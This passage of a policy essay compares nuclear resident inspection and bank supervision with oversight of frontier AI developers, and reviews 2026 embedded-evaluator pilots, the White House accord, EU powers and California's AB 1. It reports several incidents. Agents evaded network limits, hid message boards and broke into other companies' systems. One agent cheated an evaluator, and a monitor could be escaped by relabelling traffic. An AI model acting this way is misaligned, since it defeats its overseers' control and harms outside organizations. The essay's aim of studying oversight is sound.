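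Nilsen's CNN report from before the vote, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...*, includes Groom's remark and several objections. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, and Edwin Lyman of UCS were mainly worried about the agency's independence from the White House. An unnamed NRC employee said inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought problems would go unnoticed. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to reductions as such but said the NRC had to check whether it had done the right thing.

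A senior official inside the agency also dissented. The sign-off sheet for King's paper shows that the official who signed for Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse, did not concur. The objection, which was not published, concerned the higher threshold for recording findings.

The detection problem weakens Groom's argument. An inspection may find little because the plants have few faults or because the inspection misses them. King made a similar argument for abolishing the problem-fixing team. In ten years, inspectors had made 12 white findings under that procedure, none of them from the team visits. But at Davis-Besse, such a team had the crucial report on its list and passed over it, so its lack of findings did not show that the plant was healthy. The NRC has stronger evidence when it cites shutdowns and near-accidents, and King did give those more weight than green findings.

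The critics have a gap in their case too. None of them showed how many serious faults the lost hours would have caught. If the NRC has cut the least useful hours, the answer could be very few. As a rough upper guess, suppose that every hour is equally likely to turn up a given fault, and that the old programme missed 40 per cent of faults. With 62 per cent of the hours, inspectors would miss

0.4^0.62 ≈ 0.57

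or 57 per cent, as in the last row of the example above. The plant would need about 30 per cent fewer faults just to keep the number of missed ones where it was. Fewer inspections might also make staff less careful and so increase the number of faults, although the evidence for that kind of deterrence is thin.

The cuts are easier to defend for faults that soon become obvious than for faults that stay hidden. King listed as one drawback that inspectors may miss some dormant problems without large teams to study a plant's design. Millstone's departures from its design and the flood barrier problems in Arkansas were of this kind, and the commissioners made their deepest cuts in engineering inspections. The plan also folds the residents' separate flood inspection into other procedures and reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. Better maintenance and examinations since 2002 may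 justify spending fewer hours on corrosion, but a low number of findings alone cannot.

The NRC can restore inspections if it sees a significant decline in safety, and it plans to review the new programme by December 2028. The review will be difficult. The number of green findings will almost certainly fall, because the NRC raised the threshold for recording them in the same year that it cut inspection hours. It also cancelled a planned review of the old engineering inspections, which could have served as a baseline, and it cut hours at every plant, so there is no comparison group. It could still create one by sending full-sized teams to a few randomly chosen plants and counting the serious faults that the lighter inspections had missed.

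## The argument for supervising AI developers continuously

The NRC combines several kinds of oversight at every plant. A government overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could adopt any one of these without the rest, though proposals often treat them as a package.

| Kind of oversight | What it involves | At a reactor | At an AI developer |
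|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission before an activity starts | The operating licence | A test that a model must pass before release |
| Periodic audit | A check at set intervals against a stated standard | The engineering inspection every three years | A yearly check that the company followed its own safety policy |
| Supervision | Officials with wide rights to information and discretion over how to act on it | The NRC's rights of access and its power to order a shutdown | Officials who can read internal test results and delay a model |
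| Continuous monitoring | A steady flow of data, often read by software | The leak rates that residents track | A live feed from the software that watches a company's AI agents |
| Physical residence | An overseer whose permanent workplace is at the company | The resident inspector | An outside evaluator with a desk and an entry badge |

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a system close to licensing, in which the government would require technical testing of frontier models, as it does for aircraft. The campaign group ControlAI proposes also licensing developers who build applications on an approved model, with automatic approval if their changes do not make the model significantly more capable.

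That September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Such access is close to physical residence, but it doesn't give evaluators the powers of a supervisor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues 2026) points out that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

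Regulators can also monitor continuously without placing officials on site. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US brokers, uses software to search reports of securities trades for signs of market manipulation. This works because every trade produces the same kind of record. The software cannot detect what a supervisor might learn by asking a trader an unexpected question.

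### The case for supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a law that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

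Wills thinks supervision suits a field where nobody yet knows which rules to write, because the government could build expertise and hold back on rigid requirements until it had evidence of danger. But he argues in his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

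Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position in *From Principles to Rules*. They would start with broad duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and have regulators watch closely how developers meet them. They add that some regulators might be "permanently located in the developers' offices," but do not develop the idea. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and developers know more than regulators but have different incentives from the public. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably prefer detailed rules.

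The US government has not adopted anything like this. Koonin describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators.

The full argument for supervising AI developers continuously consists of five claims: a failure could do enormous harm, the developers are complex and opaque, the risk can change between scheduled checks, developers can game fixed reports, and there are few enough developers to watch closely.

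### How much harm a failure could do

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list the main fears: large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and systems that act on their own and deceive the people who run them. They also acknowledge that much of this is disputed. In some experiments, for example, models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagree about whether models would behave this way outside the laboratory.

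A sceptic can reject the claim altogether. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts low odds on a catastrophe and would normally rely on existing laws for each industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this disagreement by finding out how dangerous the systems are. Supervision would produce useful evidence whichever side is right, but it would also have costs either way.

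Some invented figures show where the disagreement lies. Suppose the government put 20 supervisors at each of ten companies, at $500,000 a person, or $100 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the supervisors would pay for themselves by lowering its yearly probability by

$100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely might accept that. But if supervision also held up useful products and cost the economy $10 billion a year, it would have to lower the probability by about 1 in 100, and a sceptic who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that would have to say no. The supervisors' salaries therefore matter much less than how far they slow the companies down.

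### Complex companies and opaque models

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

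This supports the claim that the companies are hard to understand, but it counts against the conclusion that outsiders should watch them all the time. OpenAI's engineers worked there every day and still missed the meaning of what they saw, much as the inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the boric acid and the leak for years without recognizing what they meant. The audit found what people who were there every day had missed. A supervisor would need time to go back over odd events and enough expertise to recognize which ones matter.

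That expertise barely exists yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale. But supervisors may not have to measure a model's danger themselves. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest US banking groups, mainly judges whether a bank has good procedures for finding and controlling its own risks, and examines the data when it doubts the bank's answers. Schuett and colleagues also expect regulators to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. However, procedures that look good on paper can hide bad results, as the favourable review of Davis-Besse's corrosion programme showed.

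### Risks that arise between checks

A test before public release cannot catch a danger that arises while a company is still using the model internally. All of the OpenAI agents' activity took place during internal training and tests. It also changed quickly. OpenAI erased the message board that the agents had set up and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

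Infrequent checks would probably miss an episode like this. If a problem lasts two months, an annual inspection on a random date has a one-in-six chance of falling within it, and a quarterly inspection has a two-in-three chance. Inspectors who were there at the right time would still have to notice the problem.

Internal use also matters because developers now use their models to build the next ones. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, and wants developers to slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. A fault in a model that helps to train its successor could spread to the successor before anyone outside the company had seen either model. Of the five claims, this one has the best evidence and most clearly favours supervision over a licence or an annual audit.

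But supervisors can be slow too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes bank examinations that occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks and are too rigid for fast-changing conditions. Most of the OpenAI episode could have happened during a single examination of that length. An AI supervisor would need something like the general observation that NRC resident inspectors do, so that it could look into small questions without opening a formal inspection.

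### Reports that companies write themselves

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' abilities and risks, but Dario Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). A supervisor with a right to the underlying records could choose different ones to examine each time, so the company could not prepare only for the questions it expected.

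Overseeing AI involves a difficulty that overseeing banks and reactors does not, because the system being examined can also cheat. The OpenAI agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Chris Hughes's Financial Times column *AI Companies Need "Close Oversight"* (2026) proposes drills in which a company's staff must override an AI system by hand or shut it down, in a scenario they have not seen before.

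There is less evidence that AI companies have deliberately misled regulators. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic had not known about these cases before the search. A supervisor responsible for every developer could have told them all to search their records as soon as the first case came to light.

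Supervisors would still depend partly on the companies. No team could read 141,000 records, so it would have to rely on software or company staff to select the ones that deserved attention.

### How many companies there are to watch

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten. Assigning 20 supervisors to each would take 100 to 200 people, roughly the number of resident inspectors the NRC has at operating plants.

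Defining which companies belong on the list is harder. Wills suggests a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, set such a threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly this approach went wrong. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This fits supervision better, because supervisors watch a company's whole operation and a company cannot escape them by making a smaller model.

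Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A US supervisor also has no authority over developers abroad. By mid-2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, had copied the method behind o1.

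Supervision could still cover a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a supervisor would have to act beforehand. Supervision could also give governments early warning of abilities likely to spread later. But it cannot control what happens after publication, which would need separate rules. Under one proposal for an industry-run regulator, discussed in Lawfare, the government agency overseeing that regulator would write those rules.

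The number of companies could also grow. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns against heavy early regulation based on assumptions about the technology that may stop being true. If dozens of companies could build dangerous models cheaply, the government would find it much harder to afford a dedicated team at each and would probably have to reserve close supervision for a few.

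### Discretion and the rule of law

Wills admits that supervisors may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or use their powers so vigorously that they block useful inventions. The banks' lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, already complains that supervision by more than 5,000 examiners has become "operational control of our nation's banks," as quoted in American Affairs.

The banks have an obvious interest, but legal scholars have raised related concerns. Skinner (2025) describes a growing feeling that bank regulators make their own law instead of filling in the details of Congress's. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes that the agencies have declared their guidance non-binding but have said little about how supervision should work alongside the formal rules. A bank may therefore feel unable to refuse a request that has no legal force, because the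 same official will return next month. US nuclear utilities made much the same complaint in 1994.

Wills replies that discretion lets supervisors respond mildly to mild problems and reward companies that cooperate. This is true, but critics worry about companies getting gentler treatment for being agreeable. In *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, Tarullo defends supervision on different grounds, arguing that it depends on repeated exchanges between officials and banks, and that legal doctrines designed for all agencies can fit it badly.

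A better approach is to give inspectors great freedom over what to look at, since nobody can list the dangers in advance, and less freedom over the consequences of what they find. The NRC divides its discretion in roughly this way. Resident inspectors have free access to the plant, and the Action Matrix guides the agency's response.

Other critics would avoid a powerful government supervisor. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. If such standards and audits worked, AI supervision would fail Wills's test of necessity. But auditors need settled standards, and AI safety practices are still too immature to provide them for many risks. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argues from financial history that self-regulatory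 bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Banks as the comparison

Some supporters of supervision consider banks a better model than reactors because a bank's risks change quickly and can spread through the whole economy, and because most of its work takes place in documents and data. They also argue that AI supervisors would not need to live near the companies or work in their offices.

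In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the banks sent them. They also met regularly with managers and asked them how they had become comfortable with particular decisions. Besides this routine work, the teams examined selected subjects in depth. Bank supervisors call an inspection "on-site" when they gather private information directly from the bank, even if they do it from their own desks.

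The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at large banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The British approach shows that a regulator can supervise a complex company from outside, but not that this works equally well. Both countries had major bank failures in 2008, so neither arrangement is clearly better.

Close supervision has not reliably prevented trouble since then either. Critics of the bank model, including the blog post *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), point to the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic. Hughes, who favours the model, concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger without acting effectively, which also happened at Millstone.

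After 2008, bank supervisors put more effort into examining the same issue at several banks at once, because they had missed the risks that banks posed to one another when they watched each bank separately. The similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that AI supervisors should examine issues across developers from the start.

Like NRC oversight, US bank supervision is becoming lighter. Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* describes how the Federal Reserve has raised the threshold for formally citing banks and told examiners to focus less on documentation and more on core financial risks. Supporters say this corrects bureaucratic excess, while critics fear examiners will miss new dangers.

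Bank supervision is a good guide to organizing the staff who oversee AI developers, but a worse one to how early they must act. When a bank fails, the government can protect depositors and a central bank can lend to other banks. Nobody can do anything comparable once a thief has copied a dangerous model. In this respect an AI developer is more like a reactor, because the regulator has to step in before an accident.

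### What still needs someone in the building

Much of a resident inspector's daily work could be done remotely. A supervisor in another city could read the logs, screen fault reports and join the morning meeting by video. With automatic alerts and a number to call, the supervisor could also respond quickly to an incident. Software could search every record, whereas a resident walking around a plant sees only part of it.

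Physical presence also gives a resident inspector an independent view, since he can look at a corroded pipe without asking the licensee for a photograph. This benefit mostly disappears at an AI company, where even a supervisor with a desk on site would see the models only through the company's own software. The supervisor needs the right to search the original records, which does not depend on where he works.

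Other work is better done at the company. Supervisors may need to examine a model's weights directly, and doing that on the company's premises is safer than sending a copy to a government office. In a shutdown drill, an observer in the room can see whether staff know who has the authority to switch the system off. But a team could do both on short visits.

The best reason to give supervisors a permanent desk at an AI company is that they can talk with employees in person. Banks make staff use company email and phones for business so that supervisors can check the records later, but staff can still talk in a corridor without leaving a record. Utility employees in the NRC's early interviews said they would tell a personable inspector more than he had asked, and such trust is harder to build by video. An employee with a safety concern could use a phone line outside the company's network, but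 might find it easier to approach someone they already knew. The evidence is mainly opinions from around 1980, so it would make sense to try the arrangement cheaply, with one or two supervisors in each company's office and the rest of the team elsewhere.

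## Outside assessors inside AI companies, by agreement and by law

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit outside evaluators to their offices and internal systems. This is the closest thing to resident inspection that AI companies have accepted, but the evaluators work for private organizations and are there at the companies' invitation. A bill introduced in California that December would require such access.

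### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei promised an outside review team desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

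Employee-like access could mean many things. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that tried to pin it down. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
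- Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
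- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

### What the early trials found

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, partly because of the risks from internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, and a model may notice the test and behave differently.

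The best evidence that outsiders need to see a company's controls comes from a trial in March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The software covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. A separate bug left some agents' helpers unmonitored. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems, so an outsider testing the model over the internet would probably have missed it.

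METR's second visit, with the safety group Redwood Research, was harder and showed that being on site was not enough. In July and August they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the visit grew from two days on site to six. The team had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, too many to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The computing for that analysis cost about $400,000, close to what a government might pay a supervisor for a year. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

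### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

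EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the six employees' company equipment and workspace. It also reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners bank regulators station at the largest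 banks.

On 5 November METR published two reports based on extensive private data from Anthropic. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publish that conclusion, so its publication is one sign that the arrangement left METR independent.

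The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the categories it had described in October. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

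Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger METR was there to assess. But much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions prevent outside experts, who might interpret it differently, from examining it themselves. The NRC also keeps security details from the public, but government officials still see them.

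### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," depending on the evaluation. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

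Apollo Research is looking for models that covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will use its methods to find problems in training runs. Mowshowitz compared Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

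Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. (Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intend.) Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each staff member, pays for computing but not for their work, and decides whether to grant any access they request later. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls its report but must not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

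METR has more freedom. According to OpenAI's post, as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. METR and OpenAI recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring software and have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow subjects, that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

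The rules on conversations with employees matter most. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

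OpenAI has some reason for these rules, since a remark in a corridor may be mistaken or may reveal something outside the assessment. But an employee worried about management is unlikely to speak if management has to join the conversation. The NRC learned of the fear in two departments at Palisades by talking to staff. OpenAI's rules remove much of the benefit of having an assessor on site.

OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a commitment to the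 White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the pledge. It meets some of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, such as Transluce's control over its own report, but not the one on equal access. OpenAI may still keep the pledge, because it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

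### Seven questions about how to design the access

Charnock and colleagues break the design of such an arrangement into seven questions. They focus on the risks from a company's internal use of AI.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal AI agents; the limits on what agents can reach and do; the alignment of models | All three, as a minimum |
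| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have answered their questions; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; at set intervals; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
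| What terms apply? | Rights of access; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere formal; a senior employee; the board; the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if all else fails |

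The paper also proposes that the developer grant any request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluators the reason. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce must ask for anything beyond the agreed list, and the company decides whether to provide it. After each report, the paper adds, the developer should publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt.

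One argument for a continuous presence is that internal systems change quickly, so a finding about monitoring software may be out of date within weeks. A developer that knows the date of the next visit can also prepare for it, and one that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so only when it expects a good result. Nuclear safeguards inspectors and food inspectors avoid these problems by arriving unannounced. AI companies might refuse surprise visits because they would need to arrange security and might have to interrupt a training run, whereas evaluators already on site would not need to give notice.

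Developers worry most about leaks of their secrets. An evaluator on site may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, logs of what evaluators look at, limits on what they can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. A physical visit can also be safer than remote access, which may require the company to send passwords or sensitive data over the internet.

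Legal risk is harder to remove. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's findings. A company that volunteers for scrutiny therefore creates evidence that others can use against it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage developers, but still recommend that they start now. The risk is also a reason to make scrutiny mandatory, because a law covering every frontier developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

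### Testing what a company says about its own safety

An evaluator with wide access still has to decide what to look for. In September OpenAI proposed that evaluators start from the company's own statements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the proposal's two main terms. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. The safety case also states its assumptions and the remaining risk. Outside assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case.

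Apollo Research's pilot applies this method to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

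OpenAI will give the team checkpoints, training data, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo Research will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model attempts subversion, and that assessors who look for it find nothing. If they would have detected nine attempts out of ten, the chance that the model is subversive falls to

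(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. If they would have detected only two in ten, it falls only to about 8 per cent, so the search has achieved very little.

Checkpoints matter for a similar reason. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. A model may also show signs of scheming midway through training and later learn to hide them, so that the finished model shows none. A company's own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

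When assessors test specific claims, both sides know what would count as a failure, but the assessors are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought to make a claim about. At a nuclear plant, the resident inspectors' general observation helps fill this gap. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to broaden in the same way, so that evaluators can find unanticipated problems. OpenAI's pilots leave little room for this because each assessor covers only one subject.

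### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in early December, after meeting a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

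By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

The accord covers more companies than the pilots do, including Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives were not among those who backed embedded evaluators in September. But it is voluntary, and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline without letting an auditor into its offices, by signing a contract for a yearly review of its paperwork.

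### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already compel companies to cooperate. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but does not provide for anyone to be based at the company.

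The EU's code of practice for these models also requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test the models. The European Commission is now considering whether such evaluators should work inside the companies. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 and defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access over an extended period. Six weeks at OpenAI might be too short to count.

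Most of the workshop's questions are ones Charnock and colleagues asked, such as how long evaluators should stay and when a company may redact a report. The Commission also asks who should grade the evaluators, and suggests a regulator such as its AI Office. That would give a public body some control over quality even if the evaluators stayed private. The workshop will only collect opinions, and any new duty for companies would have to come later.

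### California's AB 1

California's bill goes further than the accord because it would be binding. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and the state's attorney general is a sponsor. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes the bill's purpose as stationing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

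AB 1 would rewrite SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 53 already requires developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, says AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

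Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1, though he expects lawmakers to fix some technical faults. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, also backed it. Illinois's SB 315 is more cautious, requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. An evaluator inside the company could also investigate anything odd that the law does not mention.

How closely AB 1 would resemble resident inspection depends on who employs the evaluators, what they may see, to whom they report and who can halt training. If the company hired the evaluators and they reported only to its board, the arrangement would be little more than a compulsory version of the OpenAI pilots. If they had to report serious dangers to a state official with the power to act, they would be much closer to NRC residents. The bill covers evaluators and emergency shutdown in separate sections. Separating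 the two would be sensible, since NRC residents cannot order a shutdown. The legislature can still change all these provisions.

A companion bill, SB 27, would directly regulate the pace of AI development. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer can spend on AI research and make the developer wait before using a new model for that research. Someone would have to check compliance, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could verify commitments of this kind.

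### How the evaluators compare with resident inspectors

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The federal government | A nonprofit | Their own organizations; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
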